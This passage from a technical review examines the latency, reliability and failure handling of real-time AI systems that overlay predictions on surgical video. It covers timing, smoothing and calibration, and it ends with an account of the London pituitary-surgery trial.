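The 25.9 ms is an average of fast and slow frames. If three of every four frames take 17.8 ms each, the fourth has to take about 50 ms. At 30 frames a second, the frame after the slow one would have to wait, and the processing delays in each group of four would be about 50, 35, 19 and 18 ms. These are rough estimates, because the paper gives two different times for MiDaS, 21.8 and 36.5 ms. Running the depth network alongside the detector could even out the delays if the GPU had spare capacity.

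Skipping frames also means the boxes and the depth figures describe different moments. The method assumes that background depth changes slowly, which is reasonable while the camera is still. But each depth estimate stays on the screen until the next one is ready, and by then it is about 180 ms old. If an instrument is moving towards the tissue at 10 mm a second, its depth will be wrong by nearly 2 mm. That is less than the network's own average error of 3.4 mm, which the team measured against a paper scale placed in the surgical field, but at 50 mm a second the error from delay rises to 9 mm.

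If the surgeon pushes the camera forward or tissue slips out of a grasper, many depth estimates become wrong at once, while the boxes still follow the instruments and look correct. If the frame used to estimate depth is blurred or smoky, the bad estimate also persists for the next three frames. The warning about blocked views is less affected because it depends on positions in the image, which the system updates on every frame. A designer could recompute depth whenever the image shifts sharply, but this would add slow frames just when the scene was moving fastest.

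The blocked-view warning was fast enough but not very accurate. Sarkar and colleagues report that it classified 82% of 770 frames correctly. Only 28 of those frames showed a blocked view, so a program that never gave a warning would have been right 96% of the time. At least 111 of the errors must have been false alarms. The team had made the warning sensitive because they preferred false alarms to missed blockages.

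### Streaming models and long operations

A model may need information from an hour earlier to recognise the stage of an operation. If it is analysing a recording, it can also use later frames. *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "online" if each prediction uses no later frames, and "streaming" if its memory and its computation per frame do not grow with the length of the video. A model that runs during long operations needs both properties.

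At one frame a second, a 150-minute operation produces 9,000 frames. If a model compares each new frame with all the earlier ones, the last frame requires thousands of times as many comparisons as the first few. Such a model could pass a test on short clips and then miss its deadlines in the third hour of surgery. It could also run out of memory. Uncompressed frames from a camera like London's take about 6 MB each, so 9,000 would need 54 GB, more than the 40 GB on the GPU that Liu's team used.

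Their model, SKiT, recognises the stages of robot-assisted prostate removal. It stores a compact description of each of the last 20 frames, which cover 20 seconds, plus 64 numbers that summarise the whole operation so far. Each of the 64 records the strongest appearance of some visual pattern that the model learned in training. If k is the pattern's strength now and m is the stored value, the update is simply:

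new m = the larger of m and k

The stored data occupy 60.25 KiB however long the operation lasts. When the team replayed full recordings, neither latency nor memory use increased between the first minute and the 150th. The tradeoff is that the 64 numbers do not record how often the patterns appeared or in what order.

SKiT took an average of 320.67 ms per frame on four threads of a server processor without a GPU, and the slowest of 1,050 frames took 359 ms. This is fast enough for one prediction a second and leaves the processor idle about two thirds of the time. A GPU cut the average to 10.49 ms, but the surgeon would notice little difference because the label on the screen may be up to a second old anyway. The same processor would be nearly eight times too slow to update an outline 24 times a second. The timings exclude video capture, decoding, queueing and display, and an ordinary hospital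 computer might be slower than the server.

The London version labelled 93% of frames correctly in nine operations from its own hospital. On the same recordings, the versions trained in Milan and Beijing labelled 72% and 63% correctly. Even the London version switched between stages 832 times, where the annotators had marked 195 changes. Software that edits a finished recording can remove a brief error by checking the frames that follow, but a live system has to wait for those frames. *SurgStreamer*, the system that monitors surgical video for requested events, gives an alert only after an instrument has been visible in two consecutive one-second samples, and reports a disappearance only after three seconds of absence.

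Another streaming model, from de Jong and colleagues, passes a fixed set of descriptions from each frame to the next, covering the visible structures, the type of operation and its stage. It processes each frame only once, so the computation per frame stays constant. The commentary model from He and colleagues also processes frames in order, without access to later ones.

### Computing in the room or over a network

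The London team kept its computer in the operating room. A hospital can instead send the video to a server elsewhere and receive the predictions from it. Several operating rooms can then share one powerful machine, and engineers can update the model in one place. But compressing each frame, sending it, waiting for the server and returning the result all add latency.

*Development, deployment and scaling of operating room-ready artificial intelligence for real-time surgical decision support* (Protserov, Hunter and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) gave an early demonstration of a web platform that marked safe and dangerous areas for dissection during gallbladder surgery. The round trip took at most 70 ms on connections faster than 8 megabits per second (Mbps).

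An 8 Mbps link is modest for video. The London camera's uncompressed picture would need about 1,200 Mbps, 150 times as much. In 70 ms, the link can carry at most 70 kilobytes, so each frame has to be small or heavily compressed, and either can remove detail the model needs. With the Pittsburgh camera and monitor, the total delay would be about 120 ms.

The platform appealed mainly to hospitals without powerful computers. They have less need of it for small models now that a system like Sarkar's, with two neural networks, can run on a laptop. It is still useful for models too large to run on any computer a hospital would put in an operating room.

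*INAR-VL* (2026) tested software that divides requests between a local computer and a remote server, using general rather than surgical images. The study assumed 250 kilobytes per image, which takes 133 ms to send at 15 Mbps and 7 ms at 300 Mbps. Below 15 Mbps, the software handled every request locally. Above that speed, more bandwidth helped only a little, reducing latency from 499 ms at 20 Mbps to 416 ms at 1,000 Mbps. Most of the time went to inference and fixed communication delays, which extra bandwidth cannot shorten.

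Real network connections also lose data and vary in delay. *VISTA*, the test bed for remote surgery, measured how this affected people steering a robot arm by video. Working over five simulated connections, fifteen trained operators used the arm to place small objects on pegs.

| Connection | One-way delay | Bandwidth | Freezes per minute | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 3 ms | 100 Mbps | 0 | 97% |
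| Urban 5G | 35 ms | 20 Mbps | 1.1 | 79% |
| Low-orbit satellite | 30 ms | 30 Mbps | 3.4 | 71% |
| Rural 4G | 150 ms | 5 Mbps | 4.5 | 35% |
| High-orbit satellite | 600 ms | 10 Mbps | 5.1 | 12% |

When lost data made a frame unreadable, the software repeated the last good frame. The low-orbit satellite and rural 4G links delivered almost the same average picture quality, but operators completed twice as many tasks over the satellite link. Average picture quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a connection is usable.

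These success rates do not apply to an AI overlay, because a surgeon in the room can still see the undelayed endoscope picture. But the same faults would make an outline freeze or arrive in bursts, and the model would receive blocky images unlike those in its training data. A small model in the room could take over when the link slows down, much as in *INAR-VL*, and the system would also need a fallback for a complete loss of connection.

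### Large vision-language models and spoken requests

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It can handle requests in everyday language, but it usually has billions of parameters and generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, so responses typically take from a few tenths of a second to several seconds. That is too slow for keeping an outline on moving tissue but may be fine for answering a question about what happened earlier.

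*SurgStreamer* compares its own small networks and rules with OneStreamer-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, on giving alerts for requested events. The small networks and rules need about 10 ms for each second of video, while OneStreamer-4B needs 0.34 to 0.74 seconds per request. At the slower end, two simultaneous requests would take about 1.5 seconds for every second of video, so a single GPU could not keep up.

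The larger model was also less accurate on this task. Its best version scored 0.540, compared with 0.677 for SurgStreamer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and false alerts lower the score. The larger model produced alerts for instruments that were already in view and for objects that were not there. Further training on surgical data reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Four billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, so an even larger model might do better, but it would need more time or hardware.

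A slow model is easier to accommodate if it runs only once. In *SCOPE* (Mao, Creighton and colleagues, 2025), the surgeon asks the system aloud to outline the instruments. Software transcribes the request, and a language model in the cloud interprets it. The language model then calls a segmentation model, which proposes up to six outlines. The surgeon chooses one by voice, and a faster program tracks it from frame to frame.

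Grounded SAM, a segmentation model, took 1.16 seconds per attempt on videos of cataract surgery and 1.28 seconds on videos of skull-base specimens. The first attempt produced the right outline in 8 of 10 cataract videos and all 5 skull-base videos. LISA++, a model that reasons about the request in words, took 4.44 seconds per attempt and was less accurate. The surgeon also needs time to speak and choose. Mao and colleagues tested the complete system only in a mock operation, and they list faster response among the improvements needed.

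Detecting when a surgeon has finished speaking can take longer than running a model. Park, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, built an assistant that displays scans and patient records on the surgical video. It waits for four seconds of silence before sending each recorded command to a remote server. A shorter wait would speed up every response but might cut off a surgeon who hesitates. For speech recognition, the team chose a medium-sized model because larger ones, though generally more accurate, were slower.

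A hospital can also run the language model on its own premises. Zhou (2026), in *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms*, describes an assistant for operating-room equipment that uses a model with 27 billion parameters. Before it can respond, the model has to process 12,662 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions and equipment settings, which takes about half a second. The system does this in advance and stores the intermediate results, so it only has to process the surgeon's new words. Zhou estimates that this cuts the time to the first output from about 600 ms to between 150 and 200 ms, but these figures are theoretical, not measured.

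The model can handle 16,384 tokens at a time, of which about 3,700 are left for the conversation and the answer. The software keeps only the last ten exchanges, so in a long operation the assistant loses access to what the surgeon said at the start.

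## Reliability: how predictions hold up during a live operation

A prediction system is reliable if its output is correct for the patient being operated on, when the surgeon looks at it, and throughout the operation. Test-set accuracy is an average over many images from many patients, so a high score doesn't rule out complete failure on one patient. A model could score 95% by being right throughout 19 operations and wrong throughout the twentieth, or by getting one frame in twenty wrong in every operation.

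### A stomach-surgery system tested at four hospitals

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, describe a model that marks 7 organs and 11 kinds of instruments and supplies during keyhole removal of the stomach. The team trained the model on ten videos from one Beijing hospital. They tested it on five more videos from that hospital (the internal test) and on one video from each of three other Chinese hospitals (the external test).

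The main score is average precision (AP), which combines precision (the share of the model's boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects the model finds). To judge whether a box was correct, the team divided the area it shares with the expert's box by the total area the two cover. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match, and a box counts as correct if its IoU passes a threshold. The team averaged AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

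| Target | Training videos | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 classes | 0.846 | 0.670 | 0.684 |
| Ultrasonic scalpel | 0.949 | 0.923 | 0.866 |
| Pancreas | 0.855 | 0.592 | 0.498 |
| Omentum (fatty apron below the stomach) | 0.702 | 0.433 | 0.422 |

The training column shows how well the model fits images it learned from, so it is a poor guide to how the model will do on a new patient. The paper presents the close match between the internal and external scores as support for using the model at other hospitals, but this is weak evidence because, with one video per hospital, a single easy or difficult case can shift the result. All three outside hospitals used a Karl Storz camera system that the Beijing hospital also used, so the external test changed the patients and surgeons but hardly tested a change of camera.

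The overall score also combines easy targets with hard ones. In the external test, AP averages 0.755 for the 11 instruments and supplies and 0.572 for the 7 organs. More than a third of the boxes the model labelled as pancreas were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the true pancreas boxes. The organ scores matter more because surgeons rarely need help locating the instruments they are holding.

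The choice of frames hides further problems. The team took one frame every five seconds, or one in 125, because one a second gave about 90% near-duplicates to label by hand, while one every ten seconds missed brief events such as the clipping of a vessel. But a test on frames five seconds apart cannot show whether an outline flickers or how long an error lasts. The team also removed blurry frames from the test sets and accepted only high-quality videos, which surgeons had recorded at their own discretion. The external set has about 240 frames per video, which covers 20 minutes of surgery at that sampling rate. A gastrectomy usually takes hours, so the test leaves out most of the operation, probably including many of its worst moments.

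The team then used the system live in 15 consecutive patients. A laptop processed each frame in 31.8 ms on average, no surgeon reported a noticeable delay, and the surgeons rated their workload as low. The team gave no accuracy figures for these operations but reported that misclassifications were infrequent and did no harm because the surgeons kept relying on their own eyes. Two patients had complications, an infection and abdominal bleeding, which doctors treated without another operation. There was no comparison group, so the outcomes cannot show whether the system helped.

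In one of the live cases, scarring from an earlier perforation had made the edge of the colon hard to see on the ordinary monitor. The model outlined it, and the surgeon divided the tissue beside it without injuring the bowel. A surgeon would want this kind of help, but is least able to check the outline when the edge is hard to see. In the external test, only 59% of the boxes the model labelled as colon were correct.

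### Smoke, blood and unfamiliar patients

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A segmentation network produces an outline for any image, even one unlike everything in its training set, and an ordinary network has no mechanism for flagging that image as unfamiliar. During surgery, the image changes constantly as heated instruments produce smoke, blood covers tissue, and the lens fogs when a cold endoscope enters a warm body.

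The effect of a single visual change is hard to measure in real recordings because other things often change with it. Smoke, for example, appears when a hot instrument is touching tissue, so the instrument's position changes along with the haze. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by recording a surgical robot's movements in front of animal tissue, then replaying them with artificial fog, fake blood, dimmed light or different background tissue. They trained networks only on clean images and scored the networks' outlines of the instruments with the Dice score, on which 1 is a perfect match.

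| Network | Clean | New background | Smoke | Blood | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.866 | 0.931 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| SAM3, given sample points from the correct answer | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.860 | 0.576 |

UNet++ and nnU-Net perform equally well on clean images, but blood lowers UNet++'s score by 0.04 and nnU-Net's by more than 0.2. A hospital that compared them only on clean video would miss this difference. In smoke, networks sometimes mistook white wisps for instruments, while in blood they missed the parts of instruments that it covered.

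Ding and colleagues then retrained two of the networks on images from the difficult conditions. UNet++ recovered to about 0.965 in both smoke and blood, so most of its earlier loss in those conditions came from not having trained on such images. In low light, UNet++ reached only 0.940 and Mask2Former 0.865, because dark images lose detail that training cannot restore. Larger versions of the same networks made almost no difference.

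Ten teams also entered a competition on these recordings. The best entry scored 0.966 in smoke without training on any of the smoky replays. However, the teams knew which conditions to expect, and the winners simulated them during training. Their scores are evidence that developers can prepare a model for a hazard they anticipate.

The losses can be much larger for models that interpret stretches of video. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*, Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) tested three models that match video to written labels. The models correctly named the stage of a gallbladder operation 39 to 44% of the time on clean video and about 7% of the time in heavy simulated smoke. Simulated fog cut one model's accuracy from 40 to 22%, but another's only from 39 to 38%.

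Rashid and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on a small set of clean, labelled surgical clips. It then scored 39% on video with smoke, which was absent from the fine-tuning clips, and only 17% on video with motion blur. All the disturbances were at the highest severity, and the gallbladder test set had only five videos, so these are worst-case figures from very few patients.

A change of hospital or recording equipment can have a subtler effect. *IMAU-Net* describes a model that outlines the liver, trained on one public collection of keyhole surgery videos and tested on another without adjustment. The Dice score fell from 0.918 to 0.875, a drop of about 5%, while the error at the liver's boundary rose by 62%, from 4.2 to 6.9 pixels on images 256 pixels wide. The liver fills much of the picture, so the Dice score mostly reflects its easy interior, but a surgeon cutting along the edge needs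 an accurate boundary. The gap was much wider for the stage-recognition models from Liu and colleagues, where the versions trained abroad did far worse on the London recordings than the one trained locally.

Differences between patients may also affect how reliable predictions are. In gallbladder surgery, the most feared mistake is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the small duct leading to the gallbladder. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which a visual illusion was the main cause in 97%. Inflammation, scarring and trapped stones also distort the anatomy, yet the review finds that difficult operations are under-represented in the research. Of the 39 studies it examined in detail, 24 had tested their models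 only offline or on data from the same source. Models may therefore have had the least training on the patients for whom surgeons most need a second opinion.

Pituitary tumours cause a similar problem because they squeeze, displace or surround the structures next to them. *F2PASeg* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dice score of 0.92 for the floor of the sella and 0.78 for the bulge of bone over the carotid artery. Those scores depend on the model being given a box around each structure every ten frames, and these boxes would not be available in an operation. Networks without boxes could find only the three most obvious structures, which did not include the carotid or the optic nerve.

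### What a 1% error rate means over two hours

Suppose a model is right in 99% of frames, which is better than nearly all the results above. In a two-hour operation, a camera running at 25 frames a second delivers 2 × 3,600 × 25 = 180,000 frames, and the model gets 1,800 of them wrong. If the errors are evenly spread, one occurs every four seconds and lasts 40 ms, which looks like a flicker. If they are consecutive, the outline is wrong for 72 seconds, long enough for a surgeon to cut the wrong structure.

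Developers often remove flicker by smoothing the output over time. A simple rule is to change the display only when three consecutive frames agree on a new answer. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of three errors in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. In an operation of 180,000 frames, this gives an average of 0.18 false changes, or about one in every five or six operations.

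Requiring three matching frames in a row delays a correct change by two frames, or 80 ms, which is roughly the London system's total processing time. The delay grows if the model recognises a structure inconsistently. If it recognises a newly exposed vessel in only 60% of frames, three successes in a row take nine frames on average, about a third of a second. A vessel that is in view for only two frames never appears on the display.

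The one-in-a-million figure is also far too optimistic, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Whatever caused the error in one frame, such as a smear on the lens, is usually still there 40 ms later. If every wrong frame has a 95% chance of being followed by another with the same error, the 1,800 wrong frames form about 90 runs averaging 20 frames, or 0.8 seconds. The three-frame rule blocks only the runs of one or two frames, which contain about 13 wrong frames altogether. Longer runs appear and disappear two frames late, so the surgeon still sees almost 1,790 wrong frames, and the errors look steadier than before.

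Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, measured these effects on 71 recordings. An optical trocar is a tube with a clear tip that lets the surgeon see each layer of the abdominal wall while pushing through it. The surgeon needs to know when the tip reaches the peritoneum, the lining of the abdominal cavity, because the bowel lies behind it. The team divided the image into 28 sectors, used a model to label the tissue in each, and compared several ways of smoothing the labels. The strictest method allowed the labels to change only from shallower to deeper layers.

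| Method | Label changes per sector per minute | Correct labels | Median error in timing the peritoneum | Arrivals at the peritoneum missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 66.2 | 60% | 15.6 s | 1% |
| Full combination of methods | 19.5 | 65% | 2.5 s | 5% |
| Strictest | 6.1 | 62% | 0.7 s | 16% |

Smoothing greatly improved the timing, mainly by removing premature reports that the tip had arrived. But the strictest method cut label changes by 91% while raising accuracy by only two percentage points. Its output was about as steady as the clinicians' labels, which changed about 5.9 times a minute, but it was still wrong in 38% of sectors. Rapid flicker at least lets a surgeon see that the prediction is uncertain. Athreya and colleagues caution that smoother output may hide errors at the transitions that matter most.

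None of these smoothed versions could run live, because they used frames from later in the recording. In the full combination, the first smoothing step alone used frames from up to five seconds ahead.

### Calibration

Most models attach a probability to each answer, and confidence scores like the one in London are based on these probabilities. A model is calibrated if the probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If only seven in ten are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is calibrated, though not very useful.

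The strictest smoothing method in the trocar study made the model's calibration much worse. Athreya and colleagues measured calibration with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Log-loss rose from 1.35 without smoothing to 4.80, equivalent to p falling from about 26% to under 1%. When the smoothed model was wrong, it still gave its answer a probability close to 100%. The method treated each frame as new evidence, although neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so confidence grew with every repetition.

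A common repair is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. T is chosen on data for which the right answers are known. The unsmoothed trocar model needed a T of about 1.5, which would turn 99% confidence in one of two options into 96%. The strictest version needed about 70, which would turn 99.9999% into 55%. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most probable, so it lowers the confidence in a wrong answer but does not correct it.

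Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a subset of frames in which the model is dangerously overconfident. For example, a model that always reports 90% confidence might be right in 95% of clear frames, which make up nine tenths of the operation, but in only 45% of smoky ones. Overall it would be right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated despite being wrong in more than half of the smoky frames.

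### Confident errors in degraded video

An uncertainty estimate is meant to show which individual predictions to doubt. The simplest kind uses the model's own probabilities. For a pixel with predicted probability p of belonging to an instrument, the entropy is −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Another approach runs several networks and measures how much their predictions differ, but five networks need about five times the computation, which is a serious drawback for a live system.

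In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) tested whether entropy, a measure of a network's uncertainty, reveals bad outlines of robotic instruments. They degraded video with blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness or contrast, and counted an outline as failed if its overlap with the correct one fell below a set level. They then measured the probability that entropy ranks a failed frame as riskier than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance level. Entropy scored 0.481, and the network was often as confident in its failed outlines as in its good ones.

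Pham and colleagues built a separate monitor that also uses the shape of the outline, how much it has changed since the previous frame, and the brightness and sharpness of the image. It takes about half a millisecond per frame. On kinds of degradation absent from its training, it scored 0.814. A monitor could do well on such a test just by detecting poor images, so they repeated the comparison using only degraded frames. The monitor scored 0.946 and entropy scored 0.594.

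On SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, however, entropy scored higher than the same monitor (0.988 versus 0.930) because SAM2's uncertainty was usually high when it failed. A hospital would therefore need to test an uncertainty estimate with the model it monitors. The evidence is thin, since the test frames came from only three recordings, and for undegraded video the 95% interval around the monitor's score for the worst failures ran from 0.48 to 0.99.

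### Withholding doubtful predictions

Abstention means showing no prediction when the estimated risk of error is too high. *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* (2026) describes a model that locates the point where the surgeon is working, and a second model that determines whether to report or withhold each prediction. The paper compares methods of scoring the predictions by keeping the same number under each method and counting the errors that remain. Using the same number makes the comparison fair, since any system can lower its error rate by answering only the easy cases.

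*Meta-SurDiff* (2025) applies the idea to recognising the stage of an operation. The predictions that its statistical test marked as certain were right significantly more often than the rest, which the paper suggests referring to an expert. In a live operation, that expert is likely to be the surgeon, who is already busy. Another problem is that in the stage where the model did worst, with 39% accuracy, its wrong predictions had unusually narrow uncertainty ranges, so they probably looked more trustworthy than they were.

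A system that abstains too readily withholds correct predictions. With a single threshold for all conditions, the monitor from Pham and colleagues flagged 40% of the correct outlines in moderately degraded video. Hiding every flagged outline would remove these correct ones too, probably just when smoke or blur had made the surgeon want them. A system could also respond to a suspected fault in other ways.

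### Statistical guarantees and their limits

Conformal prediction is a method that replaces a single answer with a range and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. The basic version works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Measure the model's error on each one.
3. Find the error that a chosen share of the examples, such as 90%, do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of examples.
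4. Add and subtract that error from every new prediction.

If the 90% value is 12 degrees, each predicted angle becomes a range extending 12 degrees either way, and about nine in ten ranges will contain the true angle. The guarantee holds for any model, because a poor one gets wider ranges.

In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted instrument movement during pituitary surgery. Their model uses 64 frames to predict a range for how far and in which direction an instrument will move over the next eight. The direction ranges were meant to contain the true direction 70% of the time, and they did so 69.8% of the time. But they were 112 degrees wide on average, nearly a third of a full circle, and a more adaptive method narrowed them only to about 104 degrees.

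The predicted ranges for an instrument's direction and distance are less likely to be correct together than separately, since either one could fail. With the basic method, both were correct only 44% of the time. Correcting for this brought the joint figure back to about 68%, but widened the range for direction to more than 200 degrees. A surgeon would learn little about where the instrument will move from a range covering more than half a circle.

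The guarantee also requires the new data to come from the same source as the examples set aside, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. Sangalli and colleagues calibrated on six patients and tested on four from the same collection, so the assumption is reasonable there, but it would be doubtful at another hospital or with another camera. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when some diagnoses become more common, even if the images look the same. The guarantee also holds only on average, and individual classes can fall well short of it.

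Pham and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used conformal methods to set their monitor's alarm threshold. They aimed to miss no more than 10% of failed outlines and met that target overall, but only because good results on badly degraded video offset poor results on mildly degraded video. At the mildest level of degradation, the monitor missed 50.5% of failures. Setting a separate threshold for each level brought the misses back to about 10% at every level, but at the mildest level it raised false alarms from 13% to 59% of correct frames. Separate thresholds also require knowing how badly each frame is degraded. The team knew this because they had degraded the video themselves, but in an operating room the system would have to estimate it from the picture.

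## Failures: how they are detected, handled and reported

A real-time prediction system fails when its output is missing, late or wrong at a moment when a clinician might use it. The most dangerous failures are those nobody notices. A surgeon will notice the loss of help if an on-screen outline vanishes, but a wrong outline that looks normal can lead to a wrong cut.

### What the surgeon sees

Engineers usually sort failures by cause, such as a loose cable or a software bug, because they have to repair them. The surgeon has only the screen to go by, and very different causes can look identical there. Sorted by appearance, failures fall into four classes:

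- The system does not start, and the team knows before the operation that there will be no predictions.
- The system stops visibly. The outline vanishes, the screen goes black or an error message appears.
- The overlay freezes or falls behind. The outline stays on the screen but belongs to an earlier picture.
- The system gives a plausible wrong answer. The outline is up to date, steady and drawn in the usual style, but it surrounds the wrong tissue.

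When a system fails to start or visibly stops, the surgeon needs a fallback to carry on without it. A person or a program must detect a silent failure, meaning a wrong, frozen or outdated output that looks normal, before any fallback can begin. The faulty part often cannot report the fault. A crashed program cannot send an error message, and a network that labels an artery as bone may give that label as high a confidence score as a correct one. Detection therefore has to rely on information from outside the faulty part, such as a clock, a second program or the surgeon's own view of the tissue.

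### A frozen outline while the camera moves

If an outline that fits the sella perfectly stops updating, it will still look correct until something moves. If the surgeon then moves the endoscope so that the tissue slides across the picture at 20 mm a second, the outline will be 10 mm from the sella half a second later.

Two faults can leave an outdated outline on the display. The model may hang, so the display keeps drawing its last outline over live video. Or the capture card may get stuck and deliver the same frame repeatedly, so the model works normally but on an old picture. The usual defences differ in which of these faults they detect.

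A time stamp lets the display discard an old prediction:

1. The system attaches the current time to each frame as it arrives.
2. The prediction made from that frame keeps the frame's time.
3. Before each redraw, the display program subtracts that time from the current time to get the prediction's age.
4. If the age exceeds a set limit, the program removes the outline.

With a limit of 200 ms, the outline in the example disappears when it is 4 mm out of place. This check detects a hung model as long as the display program is still running. It does not detect a stuck capture card if the computer applies the timestamps, because each copy of the old frame gets a new time. The camera would have to apply the timestamps for the check to detect that failure.

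The limit also has to allow for normal variation in latency. TransGHOST, the eye-surgery software from Nataraj and colleagues, took more than 100 ms on about 1% of frames. An overlay with the same timing and a 100 ms limit would blink off every few seconds, and people would soon learn to ignore the blinking.

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog acts, for instance by clearing the outline or restarting the program. At 24 frames a second, a watchdog that allows five missed frames would act after about 210 ms. The watchdog has to run separately from the program it monitors, and the program should send the reset signal when it completes a frame. Some programs send the signal from a background task instead, which can keep running while the model is stuck. Even a well-designed watchdog will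 not detect a stuck capture card, because the model is still completing frames.

Input checks examine the video before the model uses it. Electronic noise makes each live frame slightly different from the one before, so a run of identical frames almost certainly means the source has frozen. Software can also test for a black picture, the wrong resolution or severe blur. These checks detect a stuck capture card, but they miss a hung model because its input is still normal.

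A more general check compares the movement of the picture with the movement of the outline. If the tissue has shifted 100 pixels to the left and the outline has not moved, something is wrong. Watching only the outline for sudden jumps would miss this failure. Pham and colleagues tested a rule that scored an outline as riskier the more it had changed since the previous frame, so a frozen outline would get the lowest possible risk score. The rule also did badly on ordinary errors. On undegraded video, the probability that it ranked a failed frame as riskier than a correct one was only 0.338, compared with 0.5 for guessing, although the test included just 14 failed frames.

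A video path that bypasses the model, like the one in London, protects the surgeon's picture from both faults, but it doesn't remove the frozen outline. Software like TransGHOST can't use such a path because it alters the picture the surgeon works from. It needs a switch that reconnects the camera directly to the monitor when the computer fails.

Putting the predictions on a second monitor lets the surgeon compare them with the main picture. In London, the second monitor showed the computer's copy of the video with the outline on it. If the whole program had hung, the copy would have frozen while the main picture kept moving. But the surgeons consulted the outline during pauses, when a frozen picture looks much like a live one. A small moving symbol drawn by the same program would help, because it would stop if the program did.

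The last defence is an off switch. In London this was the foot pedal, which the team had refined in an earlier simulation study, *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*. The overlay was off by default, so a frozen outline had less time to mislead anyone. Someone still has to notice a bad outline before turning it off, and the pedal does nothing if the program that reads it has hung.

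| Defence | The model hangs | The capture card repeats a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp with an age limit | Removes the outline | Works only if the camera sets the stamp |
| Watchdog timer | Detects the fault | Misses the fault |
| Check for identical frames | Misses the fault | Detects the fault |
| Comparison of outline and picture movement | Detects the fault once the camera moves | Needs a separate live picture for comparison |
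| Video path around the model | Protects the picture, leaves the outline | Protects the picture, leaves the outline |
| Second monitor | Surgeon may notice | Surgeon may notice |
| Off switch | Works if someone notices | Works if someone notices |

An age limit and a check for identical frames together detect both faults with very little computing and without relying on the surgeon. If the outline disappears without explanation when a fault is detected, the surgeon may conclude that the structure is out of view or that someone has touched the pedal. A short message such as "AI unavailable" avoids this confusion.

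### Wrong answers that arrive on time

Timing checks don't catch an outline drawn around the wrong tissue, because the frame is new, the program is running and the outline moves with the picture. Software can withhold predictions that look uncertain, but this misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

A separate monitoring program can try to predict an AI system's failures, though it may itself fail on unfamiliar data. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes such a monitor for a robot that steers devices through blood vessels. The robot acts by itself, but the same kind of monitor could watch an advisory system. In computer simulation, it detected 99.3 to 100% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps in advance. In a physical model of the vessels, the predicted risk rose before failed runs, but it also rose during successful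 ones and often passed the 50% level at which a warning appears. The paper attributes this to differences in movement, timing and image coordinates between the simulation and the physical model. It warns that such a monitor could add to the operator's workload or lead to needless withdrawal of the device.

An independent source of information is often a better safeguard. Khan and colleagues name two that the London surgeons normally consult at the same point in the operation. Image guidance shows an instrument's position on the patient's scan, and a Doppler probe detects blood flow in the carotid arteries. A smear on the endoscope's lens could mislead both the surgeon and the model, but it would not affect the Doppler signal.

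### Eight operations in London

Khan and colleagues planned to enrol six patients but enrolled eight. The same lead surgeon operated on all eight over five operating days. The system ran in six of the operations and failed before surgery began in the other two.

| Patient | Day | AI system | Main problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ran | Marked part of a carotid artery as sella |
| 2 | 2 | Did not start | Boot fault |
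| 3 | 2 | Did not start | Same boot fault |
| 4 | 3 | Ran | Outlined only the centre of the bulge over the carotid |
| 5 | 4 | Ran | None |
| 6 | 4 | Ran | Noticeably late, and outlines only partly correct |
| 7 | 5 | Ran | None, though only the sella was in view |
| 8 | 5 | Ran | None |

Both failures to start had the same cause. After a reboot, the computer tried to load an operating system over several unavailable network connections instead of completing its normal start-up. The team and the manufacturer removed those options from the start-up sequence and updated the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Neither the model nor the overlay program caused the problem, so developers who test only their own program would not find such a fault. It also shows a weakness of watchdogs that restart the whole computer, because a restart led to the failure on this machine.

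The fallback worked, partly because the problem arose before surgery began. The team checked the video input, start-up, overlay, controls and response time immediately before each case, so they knew the system was unavailable before anyone relied on it. The surgeon then operated in the usual way, and neither patient had a surgical complication.

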